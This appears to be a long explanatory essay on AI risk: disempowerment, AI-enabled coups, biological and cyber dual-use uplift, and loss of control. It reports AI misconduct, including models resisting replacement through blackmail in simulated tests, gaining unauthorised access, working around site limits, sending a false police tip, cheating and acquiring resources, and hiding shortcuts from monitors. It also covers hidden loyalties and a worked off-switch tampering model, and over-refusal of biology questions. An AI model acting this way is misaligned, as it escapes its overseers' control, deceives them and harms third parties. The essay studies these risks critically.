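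In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen questions whether humans were ever in control. He points out that a single person already has almost no power against a society united against them, but societies rarely unite like that. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against humans either, least of all Chinese systems with American ones. He also expects cheap copies of the best models to spread ownership widely.

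Cowen's point about collusion would count against the claim that AI systems will plot together, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on competition. Two rival armies can both replace their soldiers with AI because they do not cooperate. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, because people who own shares in AI companies would still have an income, and governments would have some reason to listen to them. Share ownership would help less in a country where few people owned any, or where the state could seize the shares without fearing its citizens.

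Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They contain many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow the deterioration, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organise. Jedlička also expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

This is a good reason to doubt that people will gradually lose power without resisting. But resistance may not end well, since serious conflict could do great harm or bring to power a government that automates faster. Resistance also works best while people can still refuse to work, pay taxes or fight.

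### AI-enabled coups

A small group might instead seize power quickly, in a coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies, where soldiers mostly stay loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. It considers systems that are better than the top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, together with robots that can replace soldiers.

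Today a coup needs many people, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of stopping it by refusing or revealing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. With ten people, it is about 90%. Soldiers don't decide independently, and many go along with a coup once they think it will succeed. Even so, a leader who needs only ten people is much harder to stop.

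Forethought describes three ways in which AI could reduce the number of people needed to seize power. The simplest is for AI systems to be openly loyal to a leader. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds reasonable and may be lawful. But if nobody has decided how the robots should handle illegal orders, they may carry them out. This is more likely in a crisis, because an army that fears losing a war is less willing to wait for safety tests.

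AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could tell its automated researchers to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her. That model would help build the one after it and pass the loyalty on. Years later, a model with the same loyalty might run the army's drones after passing every test. Experimenters have already trained models to conceal a goal until a certain signal appears, but Forethought considers today's hidden loyalties crude and easy to detect. Hiding a loyalty in a major model would also take a lot of human work at present, and some of the people involved might reveal it, but automating AI research would remove the need for them.

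Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the best systems. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI made progress ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A group that far ahead could hack an army's robots or design and build its own weapons in secret. It could also use the system to gain power in older ways, such as finding gaps in the constitution or swaying an election.

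A takeover in the leading AI country could affect the whole world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some writers expect whoever first builds superintelligence to gain global dominance. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks other states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If he is right, a dictator in one country still could not force the others to obey.

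Forethought's scenarios are hypothetical, and no coup of this kind has happened. The scenarios require much better AI than exists today, and most require armies to hand over their weapons to it. The danger is greatest if one project gets far ahead. In April 2025 Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a difficult science test for AI. The strongest public models still come from those three companies, so the field has not narrowed to one. Outsiders know much less about the models the companies have not released.

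### Possible safeguards

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. Independent auditors should check for such loyalties, with access to the training data and code as well as the finished model. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. These rules would be hardest to apply when they mattered most, such as in a constitutional crisis where a president and a parliament each insist that the other is breaking the law. Someone would need to have decided beforehand whose interpretation of the law the AI systems should follow.

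Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several companies. Whether this helps depends on how they divide the work. Suppose each company's systems have a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to its chief executive. An army that buys everything from one company runs a 5% risk of a coup. If it buys from three, and any one company's robots could take the capital alone, the risk rises to 14%, the chance that at least one of the three is compromised. If a coup would need the robots of two companies, the risk falls below 1%, because at least two would have to be compromised. In the past a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stood aside, so each company's share would have to be small, or the others' robots ready to intervene. The companies must also be independent. If all three used the same AI to design their robots, one hidden flaw could affect them all.

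A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought still thinks they would help, because some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Powerful people also have a reason to agree to limits now, while none of them knows who will be able to take over.

Amodei discusses the same danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, quotes the essay's warning that humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power" but recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warning. Amodei worries most about autocracies, above all China. He wants democracies to have strong AI for their defence, but would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. He also counts AI companies, including his own, among the possible threats. His June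 2026 policy essay lists the balance of power involving the state as one of five areas that governments need to rethink.

Amodei's own company, Anthropic, shows how hard it is to arm a democracy without also strengthening its government against its citizens. The Decoder points out that Anthropic has a US defence contract worth up to $200 million and that Claude runs in classified networks through Palantir, whose software immigration officers use to track down migrants. This doesn't directly break Amodei's rules. But a company that sells through a partner may not know how the government uses its model, as Amodei's answer about Minab suggests, and so may be unable to enforce its limits.

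Sharing the best AI more widely would make it harder for one group to dominate, but it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. Forethought therefore proposes different levels of access for different abilities. It would like the public to have strategic advice and general intellectual help as good as any leader's. Where public access is too risky, it would give access to legislators, auditors and many of a company's own staff. It does not expect developers to release the most powerful tools for hacking and weapons research to everyone, and it would have several people monitor anyone who uses them.

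## Could the same abilities be used to build weapons?

They could, because much of the knowledge needed to cure a disease would also help someone cause one. AI already helps beginners a lot with the desk work of biology, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, it helped them little with the practical work.

### Shared methods and scarce skill

Medicine and weapons research share everyday methods. To develop a live vaccine, researchers have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom, as The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* points out. A program that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but it would also help someone looking for a poison to use as a weapon.

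Knowing a method is different from being able to carry it out. Biologists learn by practice what healthy cells look like, how to keep a culture clean and what to try when a procedure fails for no obvious reason. Little of this "tacit knowledge" gets into print, and the difficulty of acquiring it has probably prevented some attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also tried to make biological weapons but failed, despite having plenty of money and some trained scientists.

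Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people with the skill to start an epidemic seldom have the motive, because they probably have doctorates, promising careers and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will give the same ability to "disturbed loners" who now lack the skill and discipline. He worries less about the facts an AI might reveal than about its ability to guide an average person through a long process. It could help whenever something went wrong, much as technical support does with a broken computer.

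### Toxic molecules, designed viruses and DNA orders

An early warning came from an experiment with drug-design software, which Urbina and colleagues described in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their company's software normally rejected molecules that it predicted would be toxic, but for a conference on weapons control they had it look for toxic ones instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including some known chemical weapons.

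The researchers made none of these molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted. An attacker would also have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and survive handling it. Since effective chemical weapons have existed for a century, a shortage of designs probably did not hold attackers back.

Designing a working virus is harder, because its genes have to function together. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes. They based the designs on a small, well-studied virus that infects only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the original virus. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues,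 2026) lists the work among AI's benefits to science, because such viruses could help fight infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

The experiment showed for the first time that AI can design a whole virus that works. It doesn't show that the method would work for a human virus, because the models' developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. A human virus would also have to withstand an immune system. Experts chose the template, selected the designs and did the laboratory work.

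Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, many of which use software to check whether an order resembles something dangerous. Researchers led by Microsoft tested four such programs in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer, and found that some of the programs missed many of the variants. Before publishing, they told the programs' makers and the US government, and they helped fix the programs. The improved programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

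Nobody made the proteins, so the researchers could only estimate which ones were dangerous. The study is still a good example of defenders using AI to find a weakness before an attacker did. But better software protects people only if companies use it, and US federal law did not require them to screen orders when Amodei wrote his essay. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing genetic material from a dangerous virus. In September the physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still saw gaps in the rules on DNA screening and risky research.

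### Does AI help beginners in a laboratory?

The best way to measure uplift is to give AI to some randomly chosen people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Both groups attempted five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks resembled steps in making a virus but used harmless materials. Participants received safety training but no scientific instruction.

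Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI did seem to help people get started. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of them kept cells growing, compared with 55% of the others. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

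So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they combined the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials and joining the steps.

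AI helps novices far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), novices had up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the best answers from them.

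*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies, including two more laboratory trials from 2025. One had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other had ten and found a trend towards uplift, but was far too small to be conclusive. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

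This gap may not last. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and people are getting better at using them. Laboratory robots could also do some of the work that now requires hands-on experience. OpenAI has begun to test how much of a simulated laboratory project its newest model can carry out alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) says that the company has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

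The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, on paper only, of whether a new model from the company Reflection helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. This comparison is a reasonable way to measure how much risk one release adds. But if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each release can look nearly harmless while the total risk keeps rising.

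### How AI companies rate their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish between helping a beginner make a known weapon and helping experts make a new one. In 2025 both began to treat their models as possibly able to help beginners. Anthropic tightened its protections when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make such a weapon. In July OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent its first "High" rating for biological risk (Fortune, 2025).

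| Model | Could it help a beginner make a known weapon? | Could it help experts make a new one? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Treated as yes ("CB-1") | Judged no ("CB-2") |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Treated as yes ("High") | Judged no ("Critical") |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 has poor strategic judgement, produces few new ideas and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch, such as quantities wrong by a factor of ten and figures that are really guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model often caught these errors, while others carried them into their plans. For now, the model's unreliability probably gives the public more protection against unskilled people than against experts.

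Anthropic also tested the model on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Five biologists each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the teams included a specialist in plant disease, but their plans scored only slightly higher than the other three teams' plans. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model. Five teams provide only weak evidence, but if AI can largely replace a missing specialist in defence, it may be able to do so in an attack.

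OpenAI's rating is partly a precaution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed three of four thresholds for helping beginners, two of them on tests that may have become too easy. It passed none of the four for helping experts create something new. OpenAI says it might eventually lower the rating based on laboratory trials. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives the newer model the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Two experts in pandemic science who tested that model found it weak at inventing biological threats.

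AI companies mostly assess the risks of their own models, and the European Union's rules let them choose their methods. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make the results hard to compare. In June, Anthropic was less sure than before that its best model was below the CB-2 threshold. A review by MCNAIR calls for new tests and an independent assessment of that judgement.

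Outside groups already do some testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability. But when the testers turned off the separate filters that normally surround the model, an early version rarely refused requests related to evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with every safeguard in place had refused such requests throughout.

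Trained scientists may be a more immediate concern than beginners. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company described five cases. Legitimate research and weapons research can look the same from the questions alone, so these scientists may not have been developing weapons.

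### Software flaws

Computer security is the easiest field in which to measure whether defenders keep up. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's maker fix it or help a criminal break in. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the company's first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

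*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady, but the total doubled. If the 1.4% applies to both years, attackers exploited fewer than 700 of the flaws from 2025 and about 1,400 of those from 2026. They would have exploited far more if they had used AI as successfully as the people reporting flaws. They may also exploit some of the recent flaws later.

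AI is finding software flaws much faster than people are fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since some reports were recent and maintainers don't always announce a repair. Repairs take time because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else, and many maintainers are volunteers.

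In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that as both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share *x* of them, independently. If defenders fix everything they find, the number left for attackers to use is

100 · x · (1 − x)

Suppose attackers and defenders search independently for a program's 100 flaws, and attackers can use only the ones defenders miss. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can use nine. That number rises to 25 when each side finds half, then falls back to nine when each finds 90%. Very good AI could therefore make software safer than it was before AI.

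But the result depends on whether defenders repair the flaws they find. If they find 90 flaws and fix only 4% of them, attackers who find the same flaws can still use about 86. AI that writes and tests repairs may therefore improve security more now than AI that finds more flaws.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom developed his fear of a cheap doomsday device into a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have made a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. People were lucky that nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large industry, since nobody knew this until physicists had done the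 research.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, no world authority can reliably solve problems between states, and some people would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom claimed only that nobody can be confident the hypothesis is false, not that he had proved it.

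The number of people with a destructive ability matters even if hardly any of them would use it. If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose *p* is one in a million. With 1,000 such people, the yearly risk is about 0.1%. With a million, it is about 63%.

Amodei worries about the same increase in numbers. He takes seriously the objection that few violent people would want to use a biological weapon, because it might infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at particular people, and would take months of patience to make. He expects these obstacles to delay an attack but not prevent one indefinitely, because some terrorists are patient and one success would be enough. This is plausible, but nobody knows *p*, and there have been too few attacks to estimate it well.

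He also fears weapons that no expert can make today. In 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which other living things might be unable to break down. They thought mirror bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades, and a powerful AI could shorten that time. The scientists gave their warning long before anyone could make such an organism, so it is sometimes possible to recognise a potentially catastrophic technology before it exists.

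Bostrom's main remedies are much stronger policing and global government. But a government could use the surveillance they require to crush its opponents. A less drastic answer is to improve defences faster than weapons improve. AI could help scientists detect outbreaks, design vaccines and develop better masks and ways of cleaning indoor air. If infections double every week and a vaccine arrives four weeks sooner, only a sixteenth as many people will have been infected by then.

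Amodei supports such work but doubts that it will be enough. A pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, production and vaccination. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but no one can vaccinate a country that quickly. Cleaner air and stocks of good masks partly avoid this problem, because people can put them in place before an attack and don't need to know which pathogen to expect. They would also reduce ordinary infections, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came.

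### What safeguards cost researchers

AI companies try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Both methods also block legitimate work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and loosened the restrictions in August. SecureBio measures how often models answer harmless biology questions, including some close to the boundary with dangerous ones. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model's score rose from about 37% to 57% in early November, still well short of answering everything it should.

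Some wrong refusals are unavoidable because attackers are rare. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from somebody planning an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of these while wrongly blocking 1% of the others. It would block about 1,000 legitimate questions for each dangerous one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the topic. A student who is refused help with basic cell biology can usually find it elsewhere, but a researcher developing a vaccine may lose weeks of work.

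Companies can hinder legitimate research less by checking who is asking. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser restrictions, to vetted life scientists. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also describes "trust-based access" to the company's life-science model. Vetting favours researchers at well-known institutions over equally honest ones with no institution to vouch for them. It can also fail, since a trained scientist with bad intentions may have excellent credentials.

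Safeguards cost money. Anthropic's classifiers account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and Amodei worries that competitors will save money by removing theirs. He wants governments to begin with transparency rules and thinks that laws aimed at biological weapons may soon be justified. A legal minimum for safeguards would stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones, but it would not cover a model that people can download and run in a country without such a law.

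## Could people keep control of the system while using it?

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that people could control a superintelligence. Today's models sometimes act against their makers' wishes, and outside reviewers consider the risk of catastrophe low mainly because the models are not capable enough to cause one. Unlike an attack with a virus, a loss of control would not require anyone to misuse the system and could arise from useful work. A system meant to cure a disease needs equipment, money, freedom to act and people's trust, all of which would also help it achieve almost any other goal.

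### How a harmless goal could lead to conflict

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described "basic AI drives", tendencies that a system will have unless somebody specifically counteracts them. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* lists self-protection, keeping goals unchanged, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have good goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes these "instrumental" goals as things likely to raise an agent's chances of success in a wide range of environments, whatever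 its final goal, which would include money.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built on this reasoning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Applied to a cancer cure, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company trains a system to pursue difficult goals over long periods, because a system that gives up easily won't cure cancer.
2. The system works out what success depends on. It needs laboratories, computing power and cooperation, and it can't finish if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal.
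3. The system does not end up with exactly the goal its makers had in mind. They reward behaviour that looks good to them, and many different goals could produce that behaviour.
4. When its makers notice the difference they try to correct it, and it has a reason to stop them.
5. If it is far more capable than they are, it succeeds, and people get no second attempt.

The two authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI would quickly surpass human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and in the game of Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. These facts are good evidence that AI can exceed human ability. They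 are weaker evidence that a machine could defeat a whole society, because slow factories and experiments would delay a hostile system as well as a helpful one, although a patient hostile system could wait out the delays.

How capable the system is also affects whether it resists at all. Suppose it cares only about finding the cure, and expects its operators to switch it off first with probability *s*. If it tries to disable the switch, they catch it with probability *q* and shut it down for good. Trying gives it a better chance of finding the cure whenever

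q < s

If *s* is 10%, the system leaves the switch alone when the operators would catch nine attempts in ten, but tries to tamper with it once it has improved enough that they would catch only one in twenty. Its goal is the same in both cases, so the operators would have had no warning from the weaker version's good behaviour.

### Objections

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that machines would try to protect themselves. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured ancestors who did. Machines did not evolve this way, so they need not have a drive for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot can't fetch the coffee once it is dead, so even a robot with no instincts has a reason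 to stay switched on. LeCun answers that designers can write safeguards into a machine's objectives. These should work for dangers the designers have thought of, but may not work for others.

Tests of language models give each of them some support. According to The Jerusalem Post, in 2025 Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios set in a simulated company, most often when it faced replacement or its goals conflicted. Nobody had built in a wish to survive. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now thinks the model picked up the behaviour from internet text about evil, self-interested AI, and that newer models are completely free of it. If so, LeCun is right that a machine need not have a drive to survive, but it can acquire one by accident. The scenarios were designed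 to provoke misconduct, so the 96% figure does not show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine Bostrom's thesis, asking what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep the same desires and keep more choices open for later. He found no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or gaining resources, and concluded that the thesis only weakly supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. This usefully corrects the claim that nearly every goal leads to a grab for power. But companies don't choose an AI's goals at random. They train it for long projects, where keeping choices open usually takes money and equipment, and they can also train it to accept correction.

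In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Russell and colleagues suggested another remedy, keeping the machine unsure of what people want. If the machine gives a plan a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm, acting at once is worth 2 units on average. Asking a person who knows whether the plan is good or harmful is worth 6, because that person would stop it only if it was harmful. If the person is right a fraction *r* of the time, asking is worth 10*r* − 4, which is more than acting at once is worth when *r* is above 60%.

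However, once the machine is 95% sure that the plan is good, asking a person helps only if that person is right more than 95% of the time. A superintelligence might seldom meet someone that reliable. If it were wrongly confident, it would stop asking when people most needed the off switch.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at ordinary jobs long before anybody gave it much power. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which an AI told to make paperclips causes a catastrophe by doing so, but it doesn't apply to a system that understands its instructions and behaves well until it has the power to do otherwise.

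Some computer scientists have tried to prove that control is impossible. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a checker that can always tell whether a program will harm people. They describe a program that runs some other program and does harm only if that one finishes. The checker's answer would reveal whether the other program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so such a checker can't exist.

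The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker for all possible programs. Engineers can build a program they can verify, as Breitner did with the checker for Lean proofs. Nobody can currently do the same for a large neural network. This is a serious problem, but not one that is mathematically impossible to solve.

### Which uses are riskiest?

How much losing control would matter depends on what people use the system for. Within science, *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes specialised programs such as AlphaFold, assistants that respond to requests, agents that break a goal into steps by themselves, and systems that also run laboratory robots. Each has more autonomy than the one before, although the boundary between assistants and agents is blurred. Bostrom's oracle, genie and sovereign also increase in autonomy, in that order.

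The table compares the main proposals on three things that affect the risk: how autonomous the system is, how easily people can check its output, and whether they can undo a mistake.

| Use | Autonomy it needs | How people can check the output | Can they undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Low, apart from computing power | A program checks every step | Yes |
| Find what benefits a citizen is entitled to | Low | An official compares the answer with the law | Usually, with back payments |
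| Diagnose a patient | Low to moderate | More tests, and how the patient does | Sometimes |
| Design a drug candidate | Moderate | Laboratory tests and years of trials | Mostly, if an early trial reveals it |
| Run a laboratory as a "virtual biologist" | High | Other laboratories repeat the main experiments | Not if something dangerous escapes |
| Verify a treaty | Moderate, with access to secrets | Poorly, because a missed violation looks like compliance | Not if a war follows |
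| Plan a national economy | Low as an adviser, high if it sets policy | Poorly, and only after years | Slowly and in part |
| Command military robots | High | Mostly after the event | No, if people have died |

A formal proof is about the safest thing to ask of a system that nobody trusts, because a proof checker will reject a false step whether it is a mistake or a deliberate trick. But the checker doesn't show how the system behaved while it worked, and ten thousand agents with internet access could do damage while producing a correct proof.

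A drug candidate takes much longer to check, but people can limit the harm by testing it in stages. A chemist can make the molecule from a recipe, so the system doesn't need a laboratory. If a drug harms one person in ten, a trial with 30 volunteers has a 96% chance of including someone it would harm. If it harms one in 1,000, the chance is only 3%, and larger trials have to catch it. Staged testing works whether the flaw is accidental or deliberate, except for harms that appear years later. The "virtual biologist" that Amodei's larger promises depend on is riskier, because it would order materials and direct experiments itself. People would then have to check thousands of actions as well as one molecule.

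A national economic plan is the hardest of the three to check. If a country's growth varies by about two percentage points from year to year for other reasons, and a plan lowers growth by half a point a year, it would take roughly 64 years to distinguish the harm clearly from chance. By then the officials who knew how to run the economy without the system would have retired. A government could try parts of the plan in randomly chosen districts, give every measure an expiry date and keep its own economists. Each precaution would delay the plan and sacrifice some of its promised benefit, and a government that feared falling behind a rival would be tempted to skip them.

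### Incidents and reviews in 2026

Several AI companies reported in 2026 that their models had gone beyond what they were asked to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic missed one of the cases when it first searched its records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

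Anthropic considers the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept working on their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal their actions or coordinate with other agents. But their mistaken belief that they were in a simulation doesn't fully explain the behaviour. When researchers changed one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and went ahead anyway.

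On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The site marked the tip as spam, but the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

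The incidents at OpenAI over the summer sound closer to what Omohundro predicted. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that groups of agents got onto the internet, coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and hacked other companies. These writers were already convinced of the danger, and their account reflects that. Even so, gathering resources to do better on a task is an instrumental goal, and nobody had to give the agents a drive for power first.

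Companies can also accidentally make misbehaviour harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but that did not mean it took fewer, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

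Outside reviewers have begun to examine companies' own risk assessments. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

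That review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. Better access may not be enough, because the field has no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or only taught it to game the tests.

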